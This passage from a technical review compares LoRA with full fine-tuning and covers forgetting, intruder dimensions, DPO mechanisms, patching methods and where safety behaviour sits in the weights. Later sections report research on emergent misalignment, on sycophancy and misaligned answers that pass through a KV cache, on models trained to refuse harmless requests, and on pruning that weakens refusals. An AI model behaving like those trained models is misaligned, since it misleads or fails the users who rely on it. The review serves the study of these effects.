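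"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" measured learning with 164 programming problems or with the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. It measured forgetting by averaging scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. The learning and forgetting scores don't always come from the same point in training.

| Training | Best score on the trained subject, full / LoRA rank 256 | Score on the other tests, full / LoRA |
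|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3% / 22.4% | 54.5% / 61.7% (rank 256) |
| Mathematics, continued pretraining | 29.3% / 20.3% | 61.3% / 61.6% (rank 256) |
| Code, instruction tuning | 49.7% / 49.8% | 41.4% / 50.9% (rank 64) |
| Mathematics, instruction tuning | 64.2% / 63.4% | 55.9% / 56.7% (rank 256) |

LoRA learned clearly less than full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. In instruction tuning, LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning, but the more common ranks of 16 and 64 scored only 35.8% and 41.7% on code after four passes through the data. LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning on code but only slightly less on mathematics. In mathematical instruction tuning, full fine-tuning gave a somewhat better balance between learning and forgetting.

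In the same study, Biderman and colleagues estimated the rank of full fine-tuning updates by counting how many singular directions account for 90% of an update's squared size. After only 0.25 billion tokens of code, the count was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it grew with more training. It was higher in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices. Many readers have taken this high rank as the reason for LoRA's shortfall.

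This estimate comes only from continued pretraining on code. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that finding a high-rank solution doesn't rule out a low-rank one that works as well. They also found that adding a little random noise to a weight matrix produces a similar spread of singular values, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean training has stored a lot of information.

Later work has narrowed the claim that LoRA learns less. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA follows full fine-tuning closely until the data exceeds the adapter's capacity, and that rank 1 can be enough in reinforcement learning. In 2024, Biderman and colleagues had already seen LoRA match full fine-tuning when they trained on Tülu-v2-mix, a broad set of instructions and conversations. Even at lower ranks, LoRA did as well in chat quality, school mathematics and general knowledge.

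### Intruder dimensions

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared the singular vectors of each weight matrix in these Llama 2 models before and after training. Full fine-tuning mostly made small changes to the singular vectors with the largest singular values, while LoRA often added a new singular vector with a large singular value, which the paper calls an intruder dimension.

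More exactly, let $x_i$ be the singular vectors of the pretrained matrix and $y_j$ one from the trained matrix. Then $y_j$ is an intruder dimension if

$$\max_i \cos(y_j, x_i) < \varepsilon,$$

where the sign of the cosine doesn't matter and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that the researcher picks. Shuttleworth and colleagues mainly checked the ten strongest directions of each matrix and repeated the count for many values of $\varepsilon$.

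A small example shows how an intruder arises. The matrix $W = \mathrm{diag}(4,3,2,1)$ stretches the four coordinate axes by 4, 3, 2 and 1, so its singular vectors are the axes. Now add the rank-1 update $10uu^\top$ with $u = (1,1,1,1)/2$:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 6.5 & 2.5 & 2.5 & 2.5\\ 2.5 & 5.5 & 2.5 & 2.5\\ 2.5 & 2.5 & 4.5 & 2.5\\ 2.5 & 2.5 & 2.5 & 3.5\end{pmatrix}$$

For this symmetric matrix, the singular values are the solutions $\lambda$ of

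$$2.5\left(\frac{1}{\lambda-4}+\frac{1}{\lambda-3}+\frac{1}{\lambda-2}+\frac{1}{\lambda-1}\right)=1,$$

and the components of each singular vector are proportional to the four fractions. The largest solution is about 12.62, which gives the direction $(0.58, 0.52, 0.47, 0.43)$. Because the old directions are the axes, these components are also the cosines with them. None reaches 0.6, so with $\varepsilon = 0.6$ the new leading direction is an intruder. The other three directions, with singular values of 3.58, 2.46 and 1.34, each have a cosine of at least 0.73 with one of the old ones.

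The effect depends on both the strength of the update and how it is spread. With $uu^\top$ instead of $10uu^\top$, the leading direction would have a cosine of 0.95 with the old one. Adding 5 to each diagonal entry is an update of the same overall size as $10uu^\top$, but it gives $\mathrm{diag}(9,8,7,6)$, which has exactly the same directions as before.

In four dimensions, every direction has a cosine of at least $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$ with one of the axes, so 0.58 is close to the minimum. In a matrix with 4,096 dimensions, the minimum is $1/64$, or about 0.016, so a direction can be nearly perpendicular to every old one.

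### How often intruders appear

In the Llama 2 models, Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruders at every rank they tested up to 256, but none in a rank-2048 adapter trained on mathematics. In RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they trained on six classification tasks, intruders appeared consistently up to rank 16 and became rare at rank 64. Fully fine-tuned models almost never had one among their ten strongest directions. The difference between the two methods was smaller when the count included weaker directions, and on code they then looked much alike.

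Settings other than rank also affect the number of intruders. When Shuttleworth and colleagues fixed LoRA's scaling constant $\alpha$ at 8 instead of setting it to twice the rank, RoBERTa had intruders at every rank and forgot more, although its accuracy on the trained tasks was about the same. Higher learning rates also produced more intruders, while training only $B$ produced far fewer than training both $A$ and $B$.

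Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, calculate how strong an update has to be before an intruder appears. Their threshold is

$$s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(BA)},$$

where $\gamma = \alpha/r$ is LoRA's scaling, $\sigma_1(BA)$ is the largest singular value of the adapter's product, and $\bar\theta$ is a critical strength computed from the singular values of the pretrained matrix. If $s^*$ is below 1, the formula predicts an intruder in the model as trained. If it is 2, the update would have to be twice as strong. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over so many directions that none comes close to the threshold.

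They tested the formula on adapters trained for mathematics or instruction following. It placed the threshold within a factor of two for 82% of matrices, which is no better than using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its matrices. The better evidence for the formula is that, given one matrix with intruders and one without, they could use it to tell which was which about 89% of the time.

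The share of matrices with intruder dimensions varied widely between pretrained models. At rank 256, it was zero in OLMo-2, 8 to 17% in Qwen and Llama models, and 91% in Mistral. A developer therefore can't tell from the rank alone whether an adapter has created intruder dimensions.

### Scaling intruders down

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues took the strongest one in each matrix and multiplied its singular value by a factor below 1. They then measured accuracy on the trained task and loss on text like the pretraining data. The table shows the relative changes in accuracy and forgetting for Llama 2 7B.

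| Adapter | Factor 0.7: accuracy / forgetting | Factor 0.3: accuracy / forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, rank 16 | −2.7% / −28.2% | −15.0% / −46.5% |
| Mathematics, rank 256 | +0.5% / −15.5% | −0.1% / −33.3% |
| Code, rank 16 | −0.1% / −13.2% | −1.6% / −37.5% |
| Code, rank 256 | −0.9% / −7.0% | −4.3% / −12.8% |

Mildly scaling down the intruders reduced forgetting with little harm to the trained skill, while stronger scaling sometimes damaged it. Scaling down a neighbouring pretrained direction in RoBERTa instead made forgetting worse, so the benefit is specific to intruders. The experiment also partly answers an objection in *VeFA* (2025) that permuting a matrix can lower the cosines between old and new directions without causing any forgetting. A low cosine alone is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, but the scaling experiment measured forgetting directly.

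Shuttleworth and colleagues describe LoRA's forgetting as largely confined to the intruders. Their Llama results support a weaker claim, because when they scaled down the strongest intruder in each matrix, more than half of the forgetting remained in every case. Some of the remaining forgetting may come from weaker intruders in the same matrix, which they did not scale down.

Xie and Alanwar also compared updates of equal size and found that those in matrices above the predicted threshold caused up to 240 times as much forgetting as those in matrices below it. Limiting the strength of the update in each matrix reduced forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model, without hurting performance on the trained task.

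Full fine-tuning usually causes more forgetting than LoRA. Intruders can't explain this difference, because full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders. RoBERTa forgot less with LoRA even when both methods reached the same accuracy on the trained task, so LoRA's advantage wasn't simply due to learning less. Intruders do help explain how much a LoRA model forgets and why LoRA's advantage can disappear. At high learning rates, LoRA produced many intruders and caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

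Training in several stages can also reverse the result. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn and merged the adapter into the weights after each one. Intruders accumulated, and at every rank LoRA lost performance on earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did, with the largest losses at the lowest ranks. Alignment training often has several stages too, such as SFT followed by DPO and RLVR, but an experiment on a small classifier can't show whether merging an adapter after each stage would do similar harm.

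### LoRA against full DPO

In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on preference tuning itself, using DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. The ranking depended heavily on the learning rate, so the fairest comparison takes the best run of each method. These are the runs with the highest length-controlled score on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Trained parameters | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
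|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 8 | 19 million | 22.04% | 41.5% | 8.16 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 308 million | 24.97% | 42.5% | 8.42 |
| Full DPO | 7.3 billion | 26.94% | 46.7% | 8.45 |

The rank-128 adapter came close to full DPO on two of the benchmarks and trailed it by about four points on Arena-Hard. Training took 1 hour 50 minutes with either adapter and 3 hours 35 minutes with full DPO. The study's main comparison makes LoRA look slightly better because it uses a weaker full DPO run.

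LoRA also needed a carefully chosen learning rate. Its best runs used 0.000005, but at 0.00002 its AlpacaEval 2 score fell to 16.7% with $\beta = 0.01$ and to 0.4% with $\beta = 0.005$. A developer who follows the usual advice to raise the learning rate for LoRA can therefore raise it too far and ruin the model.

All three benchmarks measure how highly a language-model judge rates the answers. The study also tested general knowledge and mathematics after DPO, but only for its inserted layer, so it doesn't show whether DPO causes more forgetting with LoRA or with full fine-tuning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* reports that LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning from human feedback on LLaMA-7B, but this result also compares only performance. Models with equal scores can still behave in clearly different ways. In Liu and colleagues' experiment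 with medical questions, one judge scored the two models almost equally, although the LoRA model's answers were less than half as long as the fully fine-tuned model's.

### Divergence from the starting model

In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a low LoRA rank keeps a model close to its starting point, as a KL penalty does. They used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K, at LoRA ranks from 4 to 128.

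Divergence grew with rank in all three models and was roughly ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. In the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, divergence at rank 16 stayed at or below a tenth of that in full fine-tuning throughout training. Removing the KL penalty made the reward collapse to zero in full fine-tuning but hardly changed it in LoRA.

Rottman and colleagues support this with a bound for a network with a single layer. Leaving out terms that become negligible at small learning rates, it is

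$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \mu(r)\,e^{\mu(r)}, \qquad \mu(r)=\sqrt{rk}\,\big(\lVert B_0\rVert\,\lVert \Delta A\rVert+\lVert A_0\rVert\,\lVert \Delta B\rVert\big),$$

where $k$ is the number of inputs, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are the adapter's starting matrices, and $\Delta A$ and $\Delta B$ are the changes to them. Each norm is a matrix's largest singular value. The bound allows more divergence at a higher rank but doesn't require it. The derivation also assumes that both matrices start with random values, whereas $B$ normally starts at zero. Rottman and colleagues treat the bound as a source of intuition and don't use it to predict numbers for real models.

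The learning rate is a more serious problem for the comparison with full fine-tuning. Every run used 0.000005, but LoRA usually needs about ten times the rate of full fine-tuning, so the LoRA models may have stayed close to the starting model partly because they learned less. The comparison between ranks has a similar problem. Without the KL penalty, Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128, so the higher ranks had also learned more. The runs lasted only 300 steps, with one random seed each. A direct test would compare how far models had moved when they had learned equally well.

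### Which differences matter for alignment

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) tested whether a model picks up annotators' biases during preference tuning. Every response in the training comparisons was signed with a first name associated with a gender and a race, and simulated annotators tended to favour some names whatever the quality of the response. The model initially signed with names from each group equally often. After DPO, it chose the favoured group with a probability of 0.96. The experiments used full fine-tuning at 0.5 billion parameters and LoRA at 8 billion, and the model absorbed the bias in both cases. LoRA therefore didn't keep the bias out, but we can't tell whether it weakened the bias, because the two models differed in size.

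This is consistent with the finding that rank-1 refusal training can preserve a model's reasoning. The refusal training data didn't involve reasoning, whereas the preference for certain names was in the training data itself, and a pattern that simple probably needs few directions to learn. Limiting the rank may protect unrelated abilities while still letting the model learn unwanted patterns from the data.

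Fine-tuning can make an assistant less useful if it causes the model to forget knowledge or lose reasoning ability. Most of the evidence on how LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in forgetting comes from mathematics, code and classification. The closest case to ordinary assistant training is the Tülu mixture, where LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning after six passes through the data. But in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA still substantially lowered performance on the original tasks, and a penalty on harmful weight changes recovered about four percentage points.

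Intruder dimensions could matter for the same reason, but neither study that counted them looked at preference-tuned models. It is also unclear whether divergence grows with rank outside mathematics. The finding that LoRA keeps a model's outputs more varied comes only from code. Biderman and colleagues generated 50 solutions to each programming problem and counted how many were different. The fully fine-tuned model produced fewer different solutions than the base model, and LoRA fell in between. They compared exact strings, so solutions that differed only in trivial formatting also counted as different.

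Many newer comparisons report little beyond a capability score. In *SRPO* (2026), for example, rank-128 LoRA reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on competition mathematics problems. That result helps a developer decide whether LoRA is good enough for mathematics, but it doesn't show whether the two models would respond similarly to a harmful or misleading request.

The most important difference may be in how the models respond to unfamiliar prompts, because alignment data can cover only a small share of what users will ask. Shuttleworth and colleagues measure what they call out-of-distribution performance, but they use common-sense tests and ordinary text rather than new kinds of request. The clearest evidence of a difference comes from Drake and Eberstadt, whose models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions far more often with a rank-1 adapter than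 after full fine-tuning. That was supervised training on harmful data, however, and full fine-tuning on a different dataset also produced broad misalignment. For preference tuning, the evidence supports the claim that the two methods give similar judged quality when both are well tuned, but it doesn't show that the resulting models behave alike in situations the training data didn't cover.

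## How can layers that did not change produce different behaviour?

A frozen layer computes the same function before and after training, so its output can change only if its input does. That input comes from the layers before it and, through attention, from earlier tokens. In the DPO runs with an inserted bottom layer, the model improved even though every original layer stayed frozen.

### A frozen unit that stops responding

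Suppose a frozen unit receives a number $h$ and outputs $\max(0, h - 0.5)$. On one prompt $h$ is 0.6, so the unit outputs 0.1. Training then changes an earlier layer, and on the same prompt $h$ is now 0.4. The unit now outputs 0 and adds nothing to the residual stream, although its own weights have not changed.

The same shift of 0.2 affects other prompts differently. Where $h$ was 0.9, the unit's output halves from 0.4 to 0.2. Where $h$ was 0.3, the output was already zero and stays zero. A constant shift in an early layer can therefore change the model's behaviour on some prompts but not others. The unit still works when its output is zero, and it will respond again on any prompt that brings $h$ back above 0.5.

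The neurons of a real MLP work in much the same way. In the classic version with two matrices, neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and the layer adds

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x)$$

to the stream, where $\sigma$ is here the layer's nonlinear function. The activation $m_i$ determines how much of $v_i$ the neuron adds. If earlier training moves the input by a vector $\delta$, the number inside $\sigma$ changes by $k_i \cdot \delta$. A single $\delta$ thus raises the activations of some frozen neurons and lowers those of others, depending on their keys.

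Training one layer can change a model's behaviour by shifting the input to the frozen layers after it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) studies models that apply what they learned in fine-tuning to questions unlike the training data. It recorded the vector that each single-layer LoRA adapter added at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. On nearly every task, the 40 vectors lay almost exactly along one line, with cosines close to 1 or −1. Such an adapter mostly pushes the residual stream, which later layers take as input, along one fixed direction.

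### DPO and toxic text in GPT-2

In an early study of this mechanism in preference tuning, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers and 4,096 MLP neurons in each. They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal vectors, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe was right 94% of the time, and its weights give a direction in the stream that represents toxicity. Several of the value vectors closest to this direction made insults and swear words more likely. On 1,199 prompts known to provoke extreme text, the model's toxicity score was 0.453. Subtracting one of these value vectors at the last layer lowered the score to 0.305.

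The team then applied DPO with pairs of continuations, one toxic and one not. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

The weights had hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine above 0.99 with its original. This threshold alone would allow larger changes, since two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99 still differ by 14% of that length, but Lee and colleagues also report an average norm difference below 0.00001. The toxic neurons' activations fell because the stream reaching them had shifted in a fairly consistent direction, away from the region where their keys respond, as in the toy example.

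The shift came largely from the value vectors of earlier MLP layers, even though most of these had moved in the opposite direction. This happened because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive neuron a small negative activation instead of zero, and multiplying a negative activation by a change against the shift produces a contribution towards it. These contributions are tiny, but they add up. If each of the roughly 78,000 neurons in nineteen earlier layers had an activation of −0.05 and a value vector that had moved by 0.001 against the shift, each would contribute only 0.00005, but together they would move the stream by 3.9.

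DPO left the toxic neurons able to promote toxic text. When Lee and colleagues made a few of them easier to trigger, the toxicity score went back up to 0.458.

These results come from full fine-tuning, so freezing did not cause them, but they show how unchanged weights can come to act differently. DPO could update the toxic vectors but barely changed them. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the reference model keeps the changes small and spread out, but they did not train without it to test this. They also did not measure how much of the drop in toxicity was due to the lower activation of the toxic neurons.

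### How much the toxic neurons explain

In the later paper *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, trained GPT-2 medium and three larger models on the same kind of pairs. They then set the activations of the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity direction in each original model to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quietening these neurons, this change should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity. It reproduced 24% in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

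The rest of the effect came from small changes that DPO made to neuron activations throughout the MLP layers. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons added less toxicity to the residual stream after DPO, and the others added more. The overall improvement is the difference between these two effects.

A neuron's contribution to toxicity is $m_i\,(v_i \cdot w)$, where $m_i$ is its activation, $v_i$ is its value vector and $w$ is the toxicity direction. The contribution can fall in four ways, because the activation can be positive or negative and the value vector can point towards $w$ or away from it. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons whose contribution had fallen into these four groups and patched in one group after another. The table gives the share of DPO's toxicity reduction reached after each step, calculated from their scores.

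| Neurons patched so far | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector towards toxicity, positive activation | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| Plus: away from toxicity, negative activation | 98% | 12% | 62% | 63% |
| Plus: towards toxicity, negative activation | 105% | 41% | 74% | 85% |
| Plus: away from toxicity, positive activation | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

Only the top row matches the original explanation, in which active toxic neurons become less active. In the three larger models, this effect alone accounts for very little.

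The high totals in the last row can easily overstate the real effect, because the four groups include, by definition, every MLP neuron whose toxicity contribution fell and leave out every one whose contribution rose. When Yang and colleagues patched the neurons they had left out, toxicity rose above its original level in all four models. The groups are therefore better understood as a way of sorting neurons by sign than as four separate mechanisms. The Mistral total is also uncertain, because an appendix lists the model's toxicity after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would change the total from 117% to 129%.

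In another experiment, they left every weight frozen and, during generation, changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by only 1% each, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This matched DPO on Llama, where toxicity was 0.241, and beat it on the other three models, including Mistral, where toxicity fell to 0.125. The edited models' continuations of ordinary sentences matched the real text slightly less well. Still, this is good evidence that very small changes to many activations can reduce toxicity as much as DPO does.

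Lee and colleagues' general mechanism still stands, since small changes in early layers can make nearly unchanged neurons respond differently. However, their narrower claim that DPO works mainly by bypassing a few toxic neurons does not hold up. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that DPO made small changes across many tokens and layers. Its own method reduced toxicity with larger changes, mostly in the deeper layers and at the toxic words. The wide spread of DPO's changes therefore seems to come from DPO itself and not from the task of reducing toxicity.

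### Behaviour that arrives through attention

A frozen layer can also receive a changed input from other tokens. While generating text, a transformer stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through this store, called the KV cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) used the cache to test how far a completely unmodified model can take on behaviour from a tuned one.

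They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, one adapter for each of 12 behaviours. Then they had the original model write an answer while attending to a cache that the tuned model had computed. The results depended on the type of behaviour:

- **Conventions**, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, mostly carried over.
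- **Dispositions**, such as sycophancy and emergent misalignment, carried over to a substantial degree. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did, but with the tuned model's cache its rate was 4.8%.
- **Capabilities**, such as turning sentences into a structured format, mostly did not carry over.

In the reverse test, the tuned model used the original model's cache, and most of the learned conventions and dispositions disappeared. The learned capabilities were more robust.

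The 4.8% figure comes from the most generous version of the test, in which the tuned model also processed each word of the answer as it appeared and the original model only chose the next word. Conventions generally carried over even when the cache covered only the prompt. Whether dispositions carried over depended heavily on the last token of the prompt.

Most of the effect came from a few positions, especially the system prompt and the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. These tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that training writes the new behaviour into these positions, and that the original weights then process it using capabilities the model already had.

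The 12 tasks were all narrow, and none involved preference tuning. In further runs with a higher learning rate or full fine-tuning, the tuned models depended less on their cache. A light LoRA update may therefore rely more on the frozen weights than a heavy one.

### Six objectives with the same trained matrices

Even if frozen layers produce much of the change in behaviour, different objectives that train the same matrices may have different effects inside the model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six preference-tuning methods, always using rank-16 LoRA on the four attention matrices, so all versions of a model had identical MLP weights.

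Each cell shows the MT-Bench score followed by a linear probe's accuracy at the best layer. The probe uses the residual stream to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss.

| Training | SmolLM3-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.84 / 76.6% | 6.33 / 84.4% | 7.35 / 89.0% |
| PPO | 4.94 / 76.6% | 6.23 / 84.7% | 7.37 / 89.0% |
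| SimPO | 4.59 / 76.6% | 6.62 / 84.6% | 7.33 / 89.1% |
| DPO | 4.70 / 76.7% | 6.45 / 80.3% | 7.39 / 84.7% |
| GRPO | 4.69 / 81.8% | 6.36 / 94.6% | 7.35 / 94.8% |
| KTO | 4.70 / 92.2% | 6.31 / 95.8% | 7.28 / 97.0% |
| ORPO | 4.70 / 76.9% | 2.12 / 78.6% | 5.41 / 85.4% |

ORPO badly damaged two of the models, but the other methods barely changed the MT-Bench scores. The probe results varied much more. PPO and SimPO left them almost unchanged, GRPO and KTO raised them, and DPO lowered them on two models.

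All three models had already been instruction-tuned, so the comparison shows what another round of training does to an assistant, not how a base model becomes one. The scores may also have stayed flat because some runs barely changed the models. DPO, SimPO and KTO used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and Zhu, Xie and colleagues found that DPO with LoRA at this rate hardly changed Qwen2.5-7B. ORPO's rate was ten times higher, which might have contributed to its collapse.

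Another problem with the probes is that each one used data in the format of its own method. KTO's data consists of single responses marked good or bad, while the DPO data pairs two responses to the same prompt, so KTO's probe may have had an easier task. Sinha and colleagues attribute KTO's result to the extra weight it puts on bad responses, but the settings they list give good and bad responses equal weight.

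Comparing methods that shared a dataset is safer. DPO and SimPO used the same pairs and the same learning rate, yet on Llama the probe's accuracy was 80.3% after DPO and 84.6% after SimPO. GRPO and PPO also shared a dataset, and GRPO changed the probe's accuracy far more despite its lower learning rate. So the objective seems to matter even when the trained matrices are the same.

The differences are harder to interpret. Sinha and colleagues also broke the activations down into learned features and concluded that DPO rotates features the two models share, whereas ORPO weakens them. But around 95% of the features were dead by the end of training, so the conclusion depends on the remaining 5% or so. They didn't test whether changing the activations changed behaviour, so a probe may be detecting a difference that has no effect on what the model does.

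### What activation patching can locate

Activation patching tests whether changing an internal vector changes behaviour, which makes it stronger evidence than a probe. It shows which internal vectors can carry a behaviour, but it can't show by itself which weights training changed. In the toy example, training changed only the earlier layer, but copying the frozen unit's new output, zero, into the original model reproduces the whole effect. The patch therefore singles out a unit whose weights did not change.

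The difficulty is greater when researchers patch the entire residual stream. Let $f_j$ be layer $j$ of the original model and $g_j$ the same layer after training. Replacing the stream after layer $\ell$, at every token, gives

$$f_L \circ \cdots \circ f_{\ell+1} \circ g_\ell \circ \cdots \circ g_1(x).$$

This model's first $\ell$ layers are trained and the rest are original, so the result for layer $\ell$ includes the effect of every trained layer up to that point.

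Suppose a model has three layers, and training makes the first add 1 to a measure of some behaviour, the second add another 1 and the third subtract 0.5. If these effects simply add up, patching after each layer gives effects of 1, 2 and 1.5. The effect is largest after the second layer, although training changed the first just as much. If training had changed only the first layer, the effect would be 1 after every layer. In this simple case, the differences between successive results give each layer's own contribution, but in a real network they also depend on how the other layers respond to the changes.

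*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) uses this kind of patching to compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 80 pairs of responses from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each of the 16 layers, Chaudhury copied the tuned model's activations into the base model and measured the change in $\log p(y_w \mid x) - \log p(y_l \mid x)$, the model's preference for the better response. The effect was largest in the middle layers. Chaudhury concludes that preference alignment is located in a narrow band of layers and needs only a few directions.

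Even if the measurements are right, a peak in the patching effect at the middle layers doesn't show that training changed those layers most. The low effect in the late layers is puzzling, because patching the full stream after the last layer replaces everything except the final conversion into token scores and should make the base model behave almost exactly like the tuned one. Either the middle-layer patches pushed the base model past the tuned model's real preference, or the procedure did not replace the full stream at every token.

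In the reverse test, copying the base model's activations into the tuned model had little effect. If the tuned model depended on a few middle layers for its preferences, overwriting those layers' activations should have weakened the preferences, so this result doesn't support a bottleneck either.

The evidence for a small number of directions has a different problem, which is that the paper gives conflicting figures for how much variance those directions hold. Chaudhury kept only the four strongest components of the tuned activations at layer 9, and the average effect was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations. The text says these components hold about 15% of the variance, but the table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. The similar effect would be striking if the text is right, but expected if the table is, because the reduced patch would then be nearly a copy of the full one.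 Either way, the result concerns activations and doesn't establish whether safe behaviour has its own directions in the weights.

An effect of 160 is also enormous, because it would multiply the odds in favour of the better response by about $10^{70}$. One possible cause is that activations carry information about the words the model was processing when they were recorded. Patches from the preferred response raised the score and patches from the rejected response lowered it, which could happen even if the source model had no alignment training. A control that patched the base model with its own activations had almost no effect, but it rules out this explanation only if it also inserted one response's activations while scoring the other.

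To confirm the location, Chaudhury ran a regression that predicts the patching effect from how much the two models' activations differ at each layer. The regression kept only layer 8, with a coefficient of −0.18, so a larger difference at that layer went with a smaller effect. This kind of regression tends to keep one of several similar predictors and drop the others, and neighbouring layers are bound to be similar because each passes its output to the next. The paper also describes the model as supervised fine-tuned in one place and as DPO in another. With one small pair of models and 80 examples, the study is too weak to establish that alignment is localized.

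Researchers can look for the changed weights by copying weights, rather than activations, from one model to another. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (*Weight Patching*, 2026) tried both methods on base and instruction-tuned Llama models, using simple instructions such as writing only in capital letters. They first found a direction in the residual stream that represents following the instruction. They then copied either the activations or the weights of one component from the tuned model into the base model, and measured how far the stream moved in that direction.

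On the capital-letters task, activation patching mostly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mostly identified MLP neurons in the early ones. Disabling a few of those heads ruined the tuned model's performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons start the signal and the middle heads collect it and pass it on. They also traced which neurons feed the 20 most important heads. For the heads with the most overlap, about half of the traced neurons were also ones that weight patching had identified.

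*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) uses a similar method to study facts learned in fine-tuning. It inserts tuned weights only at chosen components and tokens rather than patching activations, on the grounds that patching overwrites information and so makes individual components hard to isolate.

As in the CLIP experiments, a component's new weights may have little effect without the other changes they were trained with. Sun and colleagues saw signs of this in the early neurons, where no single neuron accounted for the behaviour but disabling a fairly small set made performance collapse. Testing components one at a time can miss such changes.

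## Can safe behaviour be traced to its own neurons or weight directions?

If refusing harmful requests depends on a small set of neurons or weight directions, a developer could protect that set and let customers fine-tune everything else. This would be useful because later fine-tuning often weakens refusals, even when the data is harmless. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral 7B to turn English descriptions into computer commands, and the share of harmful questions it answered rose from 11.7% to 21.3%.

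Part of a network is effective for safety if changing it has a large effect on how safely the model behaves, and specific to safety if changing it has little effect on anything else. Most evidence that safe behaviour is located in a small part of the network shows that the part is effective, but doesn't establish that it is specific.

### Safety-critical neurons

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), Wei, Huang and colleagues found small regions of a model's weights whose removal weakened its refusals but left it about as useful as before. This gave early support to the idea that safe behaviour can be traced to particular weights. However, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues point out in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) that freezing those regions did not keep the model safe during later fine-tuning. They also mention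 a study of multilingual models in which freezing the parameters that affected safety failed to preserve safety.

One possible reason is that training elsewhere can still change a frozen neuron's input, much as DPO quietened GPT-2's toxic neurons.

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, had more success with freezing. They propose that safety training mainly teaches a model to choose between fulfilling a request and refusing it, which is a classification with two outcomes. (The older superficial alignment hypothesis is about the style of a model's answers in general.) If safety is a single choice of this kind, a few components might be enough to make it. Li and Kim sort a model's neurons and similar units into four groups:

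- Safety critical units matter mainly for safety and make up about 1.3% of the total.
- Utility critical units matter mainly for ordinary tasks.
- Complex units matter for both.
- Redundant units matter for neither.

When Li and Kim froze the safety-critical components during fine-tuning, the model kept its safety and still learned the new task. But they froze the complex units along with the 1.3%, so protecting safety may require protecting neurons that also support general ability. Their result is therefore compatible with the earlier failures. It shows that freezing a limited set of neurons can preserve safety, but not that any of those neurons serve only safety.

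Li and Kim also aligned a pretrained model by repurposing its redundant units, which taught it to be safe with little loss of other abilities. Safety can apparently be trained into units that did little before, so its location depends partly on which weights the developer chooses to train. In the ICLR 2026 version of *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, they conclude that the neuron is the basic functional unit of safety, which is a broad conclusion to draw from tests of refusal. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), researchers have located refusal components in particular models, but this doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added on top.

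### Copying back a small share of the weights

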